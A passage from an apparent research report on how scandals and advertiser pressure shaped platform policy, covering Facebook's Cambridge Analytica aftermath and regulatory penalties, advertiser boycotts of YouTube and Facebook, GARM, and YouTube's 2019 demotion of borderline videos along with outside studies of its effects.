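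The *Guardian* reported much of the same misconduct in 2015, but only the 2018 coverage hurt Facebook. After the first story, Facebook asked for the data to be deleted, eventually accepted a certificate of deletion, and did not tell the people affected. By 2018, a whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, had come forward and Trump had won the presidency. The political meaning of the breach had changed far more than the breach itself.

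### Investors and users in 2018

Facebook's shares closed at about $185 on the last trading day before the reports and at about $152 on 27 March, a fall of 18%. They had recovered by 10 May. The shares had a much larger one-day fall on 26 July, losing 19% after Facebook forecast slower revenue growth and higher costs. The company listed new privacy choices for users among several reasons for the slowdown, and some of the extra spending was for safety and security, so investors may have disliked Facebook's response to the scandal more than the scandal itself. The shares finished the year at $131 and did not pass their July peak until January 2020.

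Many users said they were leaving, under the slogan #DeleteFacebook. In a Pew Research Center survey that summer, 26% of American adults who used Facebook said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, and 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. But Facebook reported that daily users worldwide rose from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.47 billion by mid-2018, and stayed at about 185 million in the United States and Canada. Facebook lost around three million daily users in Europe in the second quarter, which it blamed on the European Union's new data protection law. The survey and the company's figures may both be right, because someone who deletes the app can return through a browser or reinstall it later.

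Advertisers also stayed, and Facebook's 2018 revenue rose 37% to $55.8 billion. The scandal's direct commercial cost was small and brief, and any larger cost came through governments and courts.

### New limits on developers and researchers

In March 2018 Zuckerberg promised to investigate every app that could collect large amounts of data before the 2014 change, to tell users about any misuse, and to cut off an app's access to the data of anyone who had not opened it for three months. In April Facebook also restricted the interfaces that outside software used to read pages, groups and events.

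By September 2019, Facebook's app investigation had led it to suspend tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers. But a New Mexico judge found that the company notified users about only two apps out of thousands, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Facebook also fought to keep its internal report on the investigation sealed, according to Kint (2026) in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*. The report emerged in litigation five years later and showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia and Iran had had access to user data. Kint runs a trade association for publishers, which compete with Meta for advertising. Access alone does not prove misuse, and Meta argued at trial that New Mexico had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering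 evidence, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

The new limits also hurt academic researchers, who had used the same interfaces to study how news and propaganda spread. Facebook offered them a supervised program, Social Science One, whose main dataset arrived in 2020. The company admitted the next year that the data had left out about half of its American users. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising, citing its privacy obligations to the FTC. An FTC official replied that the agency's order did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track popular posts.

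Some tightening was reasonable, since Kogan was an academic who had asked Facebook for extended access for research. But outside research is one way harm becomes public. By restricting it, Facebook reduced both the risk of another Cambridge Analytica and the chance that anyone would discover other kinds of harm.

### The 2019 order

The FTC opened its investigation within days of the press reports, so the scandal clearly prompted it. But the commission could impose the fine that followed only because of an earlier settlement. The 2012 order had forbidden Facebook to misrepresent its privacy practices, and a company that breaks an FTC order can face civil penalties.

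In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, equal to about 9% of its revenue for 2018 and 23% of its profit. Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed to Stop Abuses* called this one month's earnings, which is right for revenue but not for profit. The company also accepted a new consent order lasting 20 years. As Protti, in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy*, explained after a federal court approved the agreement in April 2020, it has three main mechanisms:

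- A privacy committee of the board, made up only of independent directors, oversees the privacy program.
- An outside assessor reviews the program and reports directly to that committee.
- The chief executive certifies to the FTC, quarterly and annually, that the company is complying. A false certification could expose him to personal penalties.

The commission's three Republicans voted to approve the settlement, and its two Democrats, Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against it (Common Dreams, 2019).

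Chopra argued that Facebook had broken the 2012 order because its business depends on collecting data to target advertising, and that the new order did not change that business. Facebook could still decide how much information to collect and what to do with it, as long as it documented the decision. He thought Facebook's potential liability, including civil penalties and its gains from the violations, was probably far greater than $5 billion, and noted that the majority had cited no analysis of those gains. He also objected to the immunity for executives and directors, and to a release covering unspecified violations. The 2012 order had also required an outside assessor, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was evaluating Facebook's privacy program while the violations took place.

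The majority replied that a trial would have taken years and probably have won less. In their view, the FTC's century-old statute did not let them rewrite Facebook's business model, and limits on data collection were a matter for Congress. Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, said the order gave users immediate protection and placed "privacy guardrails at every level of the company". The new assessor also had to test the program itself, without relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said.

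Investors seemed to agree with the dissenters about the size of the fine. MIT Technology Review pointed out that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked.

### The order since 2020

Facebook built a large compliance operation. By 2020, Protti reported, it had thousands of people working on privacy projects, a risk assessment process for its use of data, and annual training for every employee. These are measures of effort, and the best outside evidence on results is unfavorable. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses serious enough to put the public at risk. The finding also suggests that the new assessor was more demanding than the old one.

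The FTC also accused Meta of breaking its promises. Courthouse News reported the allegation that until mid-2020, some developers could still access the data of people who had stopped using their apps, two years after Facebook said it would cut the developers off. The FTC also alleged that some children using Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children, could talk to contacts their parents had not approved. Meta denies the allegations.

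On these grounds, the FTC voted 3–0 to begin a proceeding to rewrite the 2020 order. The proposed version would bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, the kind of limit on the business model that the dissenters had wanted, though for minors only. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to proceed but was concerned that the ban might not be closely enough related to the earlier violations, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*.

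The dispute has since been over who can change the order. Meta says only the federal court that approved the settlement can. The judge, Timothy Kelly, ruled that he had no continuing authority over the part the FTC wanted to change, and in March 2024 an appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceeding while Meta pursued a separate constitutional challenge, as Fortune (2024) reported. In May 2025 the appeals court held that Kelly did have jurisdiction to hear Meta's objection, according to MLex's *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). Meta renewed its attempt to stop the proceeding, and the government opposed it in April 2026. Yuan and Swift (2026) say in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* that the outcome could include a ban on using minors' data to train AI or target advertisements. In November 2026 the two sides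 were still arguing over jurisdiction, and the proposed ban had not taken effect.

In 2019 Chopra named this procedure as one way to impose tougher limits without going to court first. More than three years of litigation over whether the FTC may use it gives some support to the majority's warning about delay. It also shows that a consent order can be hard to strengthen once the scandal behind it has passed.

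### California's privacy law

The scandal also helped pass a law that applies to companies other than Facebook. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had been campaigning since 2017 to put a privacy measure on California's ballot. Facebook gave $200,000 to the committee opposing the measure, then stopped supporting the committee in April 2018, during the scandal. Mactaggart gathered far more signatures than he needed and offered to drop the measure if legislators passed an acceptable bill by late June. They passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in time, with no votes against. It gave residents the right to see the personal data a business holds on them, to have it deleted, and to stop its sale.

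The act names Cambridge Analytica as a reason the public wanted more privacy. But the campaign began before the scandal, and legislators also faced a ballot measure that would have been hard to amend later. The scandal most likely made an existing proposal harder to oppose. Like the FTC's order, the law gave people more control over their data without forbidding companies to collect it.

### Lawsuits and later penalties

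Regulators' first penalties outside the FTC case were small. Facebook paid the ICO £500,000, which was the legal maximum at the time of the breach and equal to about six minutes of Facebook's 2018 revenue. It also paid $100 million to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which said Facebook should have told investors more after learning in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the data.

Private lawsuits took longer to resolve. In 2022 Meta agreed to pay $725 million to settle a class action by users. According to the users' lawyers, Facebook had by then stopped sharing users' data through their friends and improved its monitoring of outside companies (Fortune, 2023). Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, alleging among other things that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The directors settled for $190 million after the first day of trial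 in July 2025. A separate shareholder case in California was continuing in 2026. In August 2026 Meta paid $459 million to resolve the claims of 46 states and two territories.

New Mexico refused to join that settlement. In September 2026 a jury there found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, as Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported. The statements covered privacy, hate speech, misinformation and the app investigation that followed the scandal. The jury counted almost 44 million violations, and at the legal maximum of $5,000 each the penalty would have been about $219.5 billion. The judge reduced it to $25 billion, five times the FTC's fine and about 12% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

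Hendricks reports that the judge found Facebook had continued to make promises that its own employees had warned it could not keep. Some of those promises were part of its response to Cambridge Analytica. Reassuring the public can therefore create legal duties that outlast the scandal, although a cautious company might respond by promising less. Meta says the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen, relied on or been harmed by the statements, and that so large a fine would be unconstitutional. It plans to appeal, which the state's attorney general expects to take three or four years. The judge has postponed deciding whether to appoint an independent monitor.

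## The advertiser boycotts of YouTube and Facebook

Advertisers kept buying from Facebook throughout the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A year earlier, some of the largest had stopped buying from YouTube, which Google owns, because their own advertisements had appeared beside extremist videos and part of what they paid had gone to the people who uploaded them. If the threat to advertising revenue is the main reason platforms moderate, as Klonick argued, an advertiser boycott should be the strongest form of reputational pressure.

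### How household brands came to fund extremist videos

Companies that advertise on television choose the program, but on YouTube they usually choose a type of viewer and a price. Google's software auctions the advertising space when such a viewer opens a video, so the buyer may not know which videos its advertisement ran beside. Users upload hundreds of hours of video every minute, and Google's staff have not watched most of it.

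YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators in its Partner Program, and from 2012 it let almost anyone join. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) cites anecdotal estimates that creators earn about $3 to $5 per 1,000 views. An advertiser could therefore end up paying a small sum to a supporter of a terrorist group.

*The Times* of London reported in February 2017 that advertisements for major brands were appearing alongside extremist videos on YouTube. Other British newspapers took up the story, which reached the United States by late March. Procter & Gamble, PepsiCo, AT&T and Johnson & Johnson were among the companies that announced they were withdrawing advertising. Kumar (2019), in *The algorithmic dance*, cites press reports that as many as 250 large advertisers planned to freeze their spending.

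That number counts announcements, and it doesn't show how many companies stopped advertising or for how long. AT&T, for example, withdrew from YouTube but kept its advertisements in Google's search results. Procter & Gamble stayed away from YouTube for about a year. When it returned in April 2018, it bought space only on channels it had reviewed.

Analysts at the bank Nomura estimated in March 2017 that the boycott could cost Google about $750 million that year. Google's advertising revenue in 2017 was about $95 billion, 20% more than in 2016, so the predicted loss would have been less than 1% of the total. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not publish separate figures for YouTube until 2020, when it reported advertising revenue of $8.2 billion for 2017, $11.2 billion for 2018 and $15.1 billion for 2019. Without a figure for 2016, nobody outside the company can rule out that the boycott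 reduced YouTube's revenue in 2017. But that revenue grew by more than a third in each of the next two years, despite further boycotts.

### What YouTube changed

YouTube acted long before anyone could have known how little the boycott would cost. It refunded some advertisers and began letting all of them exclude five categories of video: tragedy and conflict, sensitive social issues, sexually suggestive content, sensational and shocking content, and profanity. Advertisers could also choose from three ready-made selections of videos, of which YouTube recommended the middle one. These controls required software to classify every video on the site.

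YouTube was demonetizing videos before the boycott. It already had guidelines on which videos suited advertisers, and in August 2016, when it began notifying creators more clearly, many learned that some of their videos had lost advertising for breaking them. After the boycott, YouTube enforced the guidelines more strictly and relied more on machine learning to decide which videos could carry advertisements. From August 2017, it showed creators a yellow icon for videos that would earn little or nothing.

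YouTube also restricted which channels could earn money. In April 2017 it began requiring a channel to have 10,000 lifetime views before applying to the Partner Program. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues calculate that a channel could qualify with as little as 83 hours of viewing, because a view counts after 30 seconds.

Advertisers withdrew again in November 2017 over lewd comments under videos of children. The next month YouTube promised more manual checking and said that Google would have more than 10,000 people reviewing content. Around New Year the popular video blogger Logan Paul uploaded footage of the body of a man who had killed himself. In January 2018 YouTube announced that, from 20 February, partners would need 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous twelve months, a much higher threshold than before. It expelled existing partners who fell short. According to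 the company, 99% of them had earned less than $100 in the past year.

According to PPC Land's *YouTube doubles monetization thresholds and adds a rolling Shorts test* (2026), YouTube manager Nadav Perry argued at the time that a higher monetization threshold a year earlier would have prevented the damaging press stories. That may be true of the stories about obscure extremist channels, but a minimum audience requirement could not have excluded Paul or PewDiePie, who both had millions of subscribers. PewDiePie was then YouTube's most popular creator, and Disney had cut ties with him in February 2017 over anti-Semitic imagery.

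In February 2019 another creator, Matt Watson, showed that pedophiles were using ordinary family videos to find one another, and companies including Disney and Nestlé suspended their advertising. YouTube then switched off comments on most videos featuring children.

YouTube still applies the income threshold, though it serves its original purpose less well. Since late 2020 the company has reserved the right to run advertisements on videos from outside the Partner Program, including those of channels too small to join, so the threshold no longer keeps advertisements off unvetted channels. Better software may have made this safer for brands. In August 2026 YouTube announced that the requirement would rise to 8,000 hours in February 2027, with existing partners exempt. Its advertising revenue was $11.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2017.

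### Why demonetization satisfied advertisers

An advertiser whose commercial has run beside an extremist video wants its name off that page and doesn't want its money to go to the uploader. Demonetization achieves both, but it leaves the video online. Removing the ads therefore does not directly reduce the risk that the video will persuade or recruit someone.

Demonetization also cost YouTube little. The company gave up its own share of the income from demonetized videos, but creators bore most of the disruption, and advertisers could move their budgets to other videos on the site. In terms of the reputation-driven safety thesis, *C* was low, which helps explain why YouTube acted so quickly even though the loss from the boycott turned out to be small. YouTube removed some extremist videos, but it did not change its recommendations to reduce the spread of borderline material until 2019.

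Creators suspected that demonetization also made YouTube recommend a video less. A YouTube engineer denied this, saying that its recommendation systems have no information about a video's advertising status. Jörg Sprave, a German creator who makes slingshots, published charts from his own account in which views fell when YouTube demonetized a video and recovered when it reversed the decision. YouTube replied that whatever made a video unsuitable for advertisers could also count against it in recommendations. Kumar thinks the timing is too exact for the two systems to be separate. Sprave's charts cover one channel and can't show how common the pattern was, but the recovery after a reversal is hard to explain if demonetization had no connection to recommendations.

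If YouTube did recommend demonetized videos less, demonetization would have helped somewhat to limit the reach of extremist material. It would also have done more harm to everyone whose videos the software misjudged.

### Boats, crochet and the news

Nick Schade makes videos about building kayaks from thin strips of wood. YouTube's software repeatedly demonetized them, and he found that the decision depended on whether "strip" appeared in the title. The makers of a crochet channel uploaded two versions of a tutorial and concluded that the phrase "was just bugging me" had triggered the software. Another creator posted the same video under two titles, and YouTube demonetized the one with "gay couple" in the title but not the one with "straight couple".

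A creator could ask for a human review, but under rules introduced in 2017 the video needed at least 1,000 views within a week to qualify. Channels with more than 10,000 subscribers were exempt. A successful appeal could still come too late, because many videos get most of their views in the first day or two. Schade's channel was large enough for immediate review, and he won each time, but the software kept flagging his videos.

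Under this arrangement, which scholars call tiered governance, a platform gives different classes of user different rules, resources and rights of appeal. A channel with more than 100,000 subscribers could have a personal contact at YouTube, who might explain a decision or help reverse it. Established media companies had separate contracts. After the Las Vegas shooting in October 2017, YouTube demonetized a video about it by Casey Neistat, a creator with millions of followers, while advertisements still ran on the television host Jimmy Kimmel's monologue about it. Neistat thought this was because Kimmel's network, ABC, sold its own advertising on YouTube.

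Kumar argues that news, political commentary and comedy were especially exposed. Under the guidelines, videos about war, terrorism or sexual abuse were generally unsuitable for advertising even without graphic images. The category of sensitive social issues included documentaries and news commentary, so an advertiser could avoid much of the site's journalism with one click. Sprave thought channels with recipes or lullabies benefited. Creators on the left and right accused YouTube of political bias, as did gay creators and a Black creator who made videos about police violence.

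These cases show that the software made crude mistakes and that small channels had little recourse, but not how often it was wrong or whether it was wrong more often about some groups than others. This is because creators with a grievance were the most likely to make a video about it, and only YouTube had records of all its decisions.

### Did creators stop, or find other money?

The 2018 subscriber threshold allows a cleaner test than the complaints do because it separated otherwise very similar channels. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues compared German partners who had just under 1,000 subscribers with those who had just over. Their main sample is 484 creators with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers, excluding those within ten of the threshold, who might have pushed themselves over it. This regression discontinuity design treats the side of the cutoff on which a nearby creator falls as close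 to chance. The two groups behaved similarly before the change.

In the six months after the change, creators who lost their partner status uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month than those who kept it, a large difference given the sample average of 3.2. The creators who lost their status also used fewer keywords to describe their videos, which suggests a narrower range of subjects. Their viewers' ratings were slightly lower, though the evidence for that is weaker. The sample is small and leaves out the many channels that had disappeared before the researchers collected their second set of data in 2020.

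Most of these creators had lost so little money that income alone can hardly explain why they uploaded less. The drop was concentrated among those who had been on YouTube longest, and the researchers suggest that losing the site's recognition discouraged them. YouTube excluded these creators because they were small. The study shows that the rule reduced their uploads, but not whether it reduced extremism.

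Other creators looked for income elsewhere. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube “Adpocalypse”*, studied Patreon, a service through which fans pay creators a monthly subscription. Their paper starts from a simple model. A creator has a fixed amount of effort to divide between the two sites. YouTube pays a constant *r* for each unit of effort. Patreon pays less for each additional unit, so that the return after *e* units is *ρ* − *e*. The creator shifts effort to Patreon until the two returns are equal:

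*ρ* − *e* = *r*, so *e* = *ρ* − *r*

If YouTube's payment falls by one, the effort spent on Patreon rises by one, as long as the creator still uses both sites.

To test this, the researchers followed more than 11,000 video creators on Patreon from August 2017 to August 2018. About 85% had linked to a YouTube channel, and the rest served as the comparison group. After December 2017, when YouTube announced stricter checks, creators with a YouTube link gained about 13% more patrons and 14% more Patreon income than the comparison group. They published about 7% more posts for paying subscribers but did not publish more free ones. Half of the creators who disclosed their earnings made $54 a month or less, so for them a 14% increase would be at most about $7.50 a month.

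The estimates have weaknesses. Patron numbers seem to have begun rising before December, which the researchers attribute to creators anticipating the new rules. The data also omit anyone who had deleted their Patreon page by 2022. *Staying for Discovery, Monetizing Elsewhere*, a revised analysis by Andres, Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues (2026), matched about 8,400 creators more closely and put the difference in the growth of patrons and membership income at about 9%. Paid posts increased most among creators whose material had been most at risk of demonetization. The creators whom advertisers wanted to avoid could therefore escape part of the penalty by finding an audience on YouTube and earning money elsewhere.

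The 2023 paper also claims that toxic content moved to Patreon. The researchers scored post titles with software that detects abusive language, and the total score rose by about 9%. But the average score per post didn't change, so the total rose because creators were posting more. The researchers also didn't measure toxicity on YouTube, so they can't show that anything moved.

### Stop Hate for Profit

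Advertisers boycotted YouTube to protect their brands. Three years later, American civil rights groups tried to use a boycott for a broader purpose. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests spread nationwide, and Facebook left up inflammatory posts by President Trump that other platforms treated more strictly. A coalition including the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook throughout July.

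*Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025) is a study of the campaign based on more than 100 documents and eight interviews with activists, advertisers and industry representatives. The coalition made nine demands about Facebook's accountability for hate and harassment, its treatment of extremist groups and its support for victims. About 1,100 advertisers joined, 200 of them major corporations. Some wanted to show leadership, while others were under pressure from employees or feared that silence would look like indifference to racism.

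Facebook's shares fell 8% on 26 June, when the consumer goods company Unilever said it would stop advertising there for the rest of the year. The shares had recovered by 6 July. Facebook's revenue for the third quarter, which included the boycott, was $21.5 billion, 22% more than a year before.

The boycott probably threatened only a small share of Facebook's revenue. By one estimate, the participants were worth about $7 billion to Facebook. If that was their annual spending, a complete stop for one month would have cost the company about $580 million, or less than 3% of the quarter's revenue. Facebook had millions of advertisers, and the largest 100 had provided less than 20% of its revenue in early 2019. Most of the others were small businesses with little public reputation to defend. Facebook also sells ad space by auction, so when a large company stops bidding, another advertiser takes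 the space, perhaps at a lower price.

The real loss was probably smaller still, because some participants did not stop advertising completely. One activist told Hill that companies the campaign counted as boycotters "hadn't really stopped advertising through Facebook". Procter & Gamble, which had kept its ads off YouTube for a year, did not join the Facebook boycott.

Zuckerberg told staff that the advertisers would be back "soon enough" and that Facebook would not change its policies over a threat to a small share of its revenue, but the company did make changes. On 26 June it said it would label politicians' posts that broke its rules but it considered newsworthy. It created a senior civil rights position and a team to study bias in its algorithms, promised an independent audit, and removed groups linked to the violent Boogaloo movement. In October it banned Holocaust denial.

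The campaign claimed several of these as victories. Hill concludes more cautiously that the campaign added to criticism already pushing Facebook to change. The civil rights audit Facebook published that July had been under way for two years, and the company was also facing protests by its own staff and a presidential election. The announcement on 26 June came on the day Unilever withdrew, a few days before the boycott began and while other companies were still joining, so it is the concession most likely to have resulted from the campaign. None of these measures changed Facebook's ranking objective.

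### The alliance as a shield

Facebook also responded to worried advertisers through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers set up in 2019 after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GARM brought large advertisers and agencies together with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. In September 2020 it published common definitions of harmful content, a minimum standard for where advertisements should never appear, and a scale of risk for sensitive material above that minimum. The platforms agreed to report on their performance every year.

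During the boycott, Facebook cited its membership of GARM in messages to advertisers and in its point-by-point reply to the campaign. Hill argues that this let the company show it was working to the advertising industry's standards without accepting the campaign's demands. The standards and the demands both covered hate speech, but the GARM documents did not include the campaign's commitment to opposing racism. The standards also rewarded platforms for keeping advertisements away from anything sensitive, which could hurt educational videos about sex or reporting on a war.

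Advertisers had long complained that Facebook assessed its own performance, and GARM pressed for outside verification of the platforms' figures. Unlike a one-month boycott, it could continue that work after public attention moved on. But its standards covered only what a brand could safely appear beside, so a platform could meet them while harming users in ways unrelated to ad placement.

### Boycotts in court

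Coordination made GARM useful but also exposed it to antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. In March 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, told the alliance that it might be breaking that law by organizing its members against disfavored content. By then, many advertisers had left Twitter over changes to its moderation. Elon Musk had bought the company in 2022 and later renamed it X. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several of its members, alleging that they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. The federation closed GARM within days. Hill points out that membership had never required a company to spend less on X.

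A federal judge in Dallas, Jane Boyle, dismissed the suit in March 2026 because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. X had still got rid of the organization it objected to, since GARM had closed 19 months earlier. X and the federation settled in July, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026), and the federation said it would not revive the alliance or create a similar one.

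Federal agencies have also opposed coordinated boycotts. In June 2025 the FTC allowed two of the largest advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on condition that they not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. Individual clients can still decide where their advertisements run.

MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026) reports that X has appealed the dismissal of its claims against ten advertisers, calling their conduct an "unusually brazen group boycott". The Justice Department supports the appeal, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). A company that leaves a platform on its own faces little risk from this litigation. But one company's departure costs a large platform almost nothing, and the threat of a lawsuit makes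 it riskier for many to leave together. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reports their argument that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk took over.

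## YouTube's 2019 change to its recommendations

YouTube could still recommend a video to millions of people after demonetizing it. In January 2019 the company began to reduce recommendations of conspiracy theories and other videos that came close to breaking its rules. No court or regulator had ordered the change, which makes it the strongest example of a scandal leading a company to change its ranking system.

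### The reports about "up next"

YouTube recommends videos on its homepage and in an "up next" list beside each video, and autoplay starts the first video in that list when the current one ends. The company has said recommendations account for about 70% of viewing. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on the system, came to think that it promoted falsehoods. According to EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation*, he noticed that it served more videos claiming the earth was flat than saying it was round. He could not persuade his colleagues to act, and after leaving he started a monitoring project, AlgoTransparency, in 2017.

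Chaslot wrote a program that searched for a topic, opened a video and followed the chain of recommendations. The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018) reported that more than 80% of the recommended videos the program found about the pope called him "evil", "satanic" or "the anti-Christ". A month later, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in The New York Times' *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018) that the software led people to increasingly extreme videos because these kept them watching. She conceded that good data was hard to get. Chaslot's program had no viewing history and started from search terms he had picked, so it could show that YouTube recommended such videos but not how often ordinary viewers saw them.

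YouTube's own staff had also raised the problem. Bloomberg interviewed 20 current and former employees for an investigation published in April 2019. According to TechSpot's report on the investigation, staff had proposed that YouTube stop recommending troubling videos that broke no rule, but the company rejected the plan in 2016. Executives feared that such measures would reduce engagement. Bergen (2019), in *Top Takeaways From Bloomberg's Investigation of YouTube*, adds that lawyers advised employees outside the moderation teams not to search for questionable videos.

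### Demotion without removal

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules, and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about historic events such as 9/11. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site.

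YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explained the method that December. Outside evaluators rate a sample of videos using public guidelines. Each video receives up to nine opinions, and doctors assess claims about medical treatments. YouTube uses the consensus ratings to train software that reviews hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, then limits the spread of videos the software identifies as borderline. These videos stay on the site and can still appear in search results and in recommendations to the channel's subscribers. YouTube began by demoting a small set of videos in the United States, and by the end of the year it was extending the change to other English-speaking countries and to markets such as Brazil, France and Germany.

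YouTube announced the change a day after BuzzFeed published an investigation of its recommendations (Kelleher, 2019, *Up Next*). YouTube can't have designed the system overnight, so the article can only have affected the timing. Critical coverage had been building for a year, though, as had complaints from legislators and advertisers. The best evidence that this outside pressure mattered is the 2016 plan, a very similar measure that YouTube turned down before the publicity. But classifiers also improved in those three years, which may have made the idea more practical.

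### What YouTube's 70% figure measures

In June 2019 YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that the change had reduced the watch time borderline content got from recommendations in the United States by more than 50%. The version on Google's Indian blog (2019) gives the same figure for the number of views instead. By December the company was reporting an average fall of 70% in watch time, after more than 30 separate changes.

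The 70% figure compares the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with January, when the demotion began. It covers American viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation that came from "non-subscribed recommendations", meaning recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. It excludes viewing by subscribers and viewing that came from searches or links on other sites. YouTube decided which videos counted as borderline and did not publish a list, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation.

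### Conspiracy videos before and after

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) was the most direct outside test. It followed more than 1,000 news and information channels from October 2018 to February 2020. Every day a program opened each channel's latest video, recorded the first 20 recommendations, and kept the 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended most often overall. A classifier estimated from each video's text and comments whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. In a check against human judgment, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it found 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

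At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were conspiratorial. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and reached about 3% around the start of June. Weighting each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside gives a better idea of what people saw. On that measure, the share peaked at almost 6%, reached its low point in May, and then rose. By February 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement.

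Since YouTube made the announcement just after a peak, some of the fall might have happened anyway. But chance can't easily explain the changes in particular channels. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of the rising channels mixed conspiracy theories with ordinary programs. Faddoul and colleagues suggest that creators may have learned to evade the system, that YouTube may have replaced manual decisions with automated ones, or that it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell.

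Researchers seldom found YouTube recommending videos about a flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the subjects it had named in its announcement. They found recommendations of videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in the US government, much more often, although the FBI had warned that such theories could motivate violence. YouTube may have worked hardest on the subjects that could embarrass it most.

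### Sharing on Twitter and Reddit

A video that YouTube stops recommending can still spread through links. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) examined 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from the four months on either side of the announcement. The study covered the conspiracy videos that Faddoul's team had identified, all the videos from 80 channels that specialized in such material, and videos from a network of "alternative" political channels, many of them on the far right. Mainstream news served as a comparison. The table shows how each group's average share of all linked YouTube videos changed.

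| Group of videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | −21% | −41% |
| All videos from conspiracy channels | +29% | +5% |
| Alternative political channels | −5% | −19% |
| Mainstream news | +46% | +19% |

The researchers then used an interrupted time series model, which projects the earlier pattern forward, to test whether later data departed from it. Sharing of the conspiracy videos fell by about 0.7% a day after the announcement, and sharing of the alternative channels fell by about 0.3% a day. Sharing of the conspiracy channels as a whole showed no such decline, and on Reddit it jumped by about 16%. Buntain and colleagues suggest that those channels may have moved to milder material, or that YouTube may have filled the empty recommendation slots with the channels' less extreme videos.

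The drop in sharing fits the timing of the demotion better for the conspiracy videos than for the alternative channels. Sharing of the conspiracy videos dropped in April, when Faddoul's team saw recommendations fall. A project at Queensland University of Technology found that the alternative channels' share of recommendations fell from 7.8% to 0.4% in mid-February, but sharing of their videos did not drop clearly until mid-May. Something other than the demotion may explain that delay. The study of sharing also counts links rather than views.

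### Who watched extremist channels in 2020

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 1,181 American adults who let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them between July and December 2020. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's, and milder "alternative" ones, such as Joe Rogan's.

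Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels. Viewers of these channels tended to have high scores for hostile sexism and racial resentment in a 2018 survey. About half of the views followed a visit to another site.

The researchers counted a "rabbit hole" whenever someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and was not subscribed to that channel or any other of its type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits, but to 3% of participants. If the sample is representative, that 3% corresponds to more than seven million American adults in about five months. One such video may not affect most of them, and the data exclude phones, where the pattern could differ.

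Extremist videos got 55% of their views from subscribers to the channels that posted them. YouTube's 70% figure excludes views by subscribers, and the demotion allows them. Of the recommendations shown beside an extremist video, 41% led to another one. The demotion was therefore better suited to protecting people who came across extremist videos by chance than to reducing their existing audience.

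### A penalty added to the old objective

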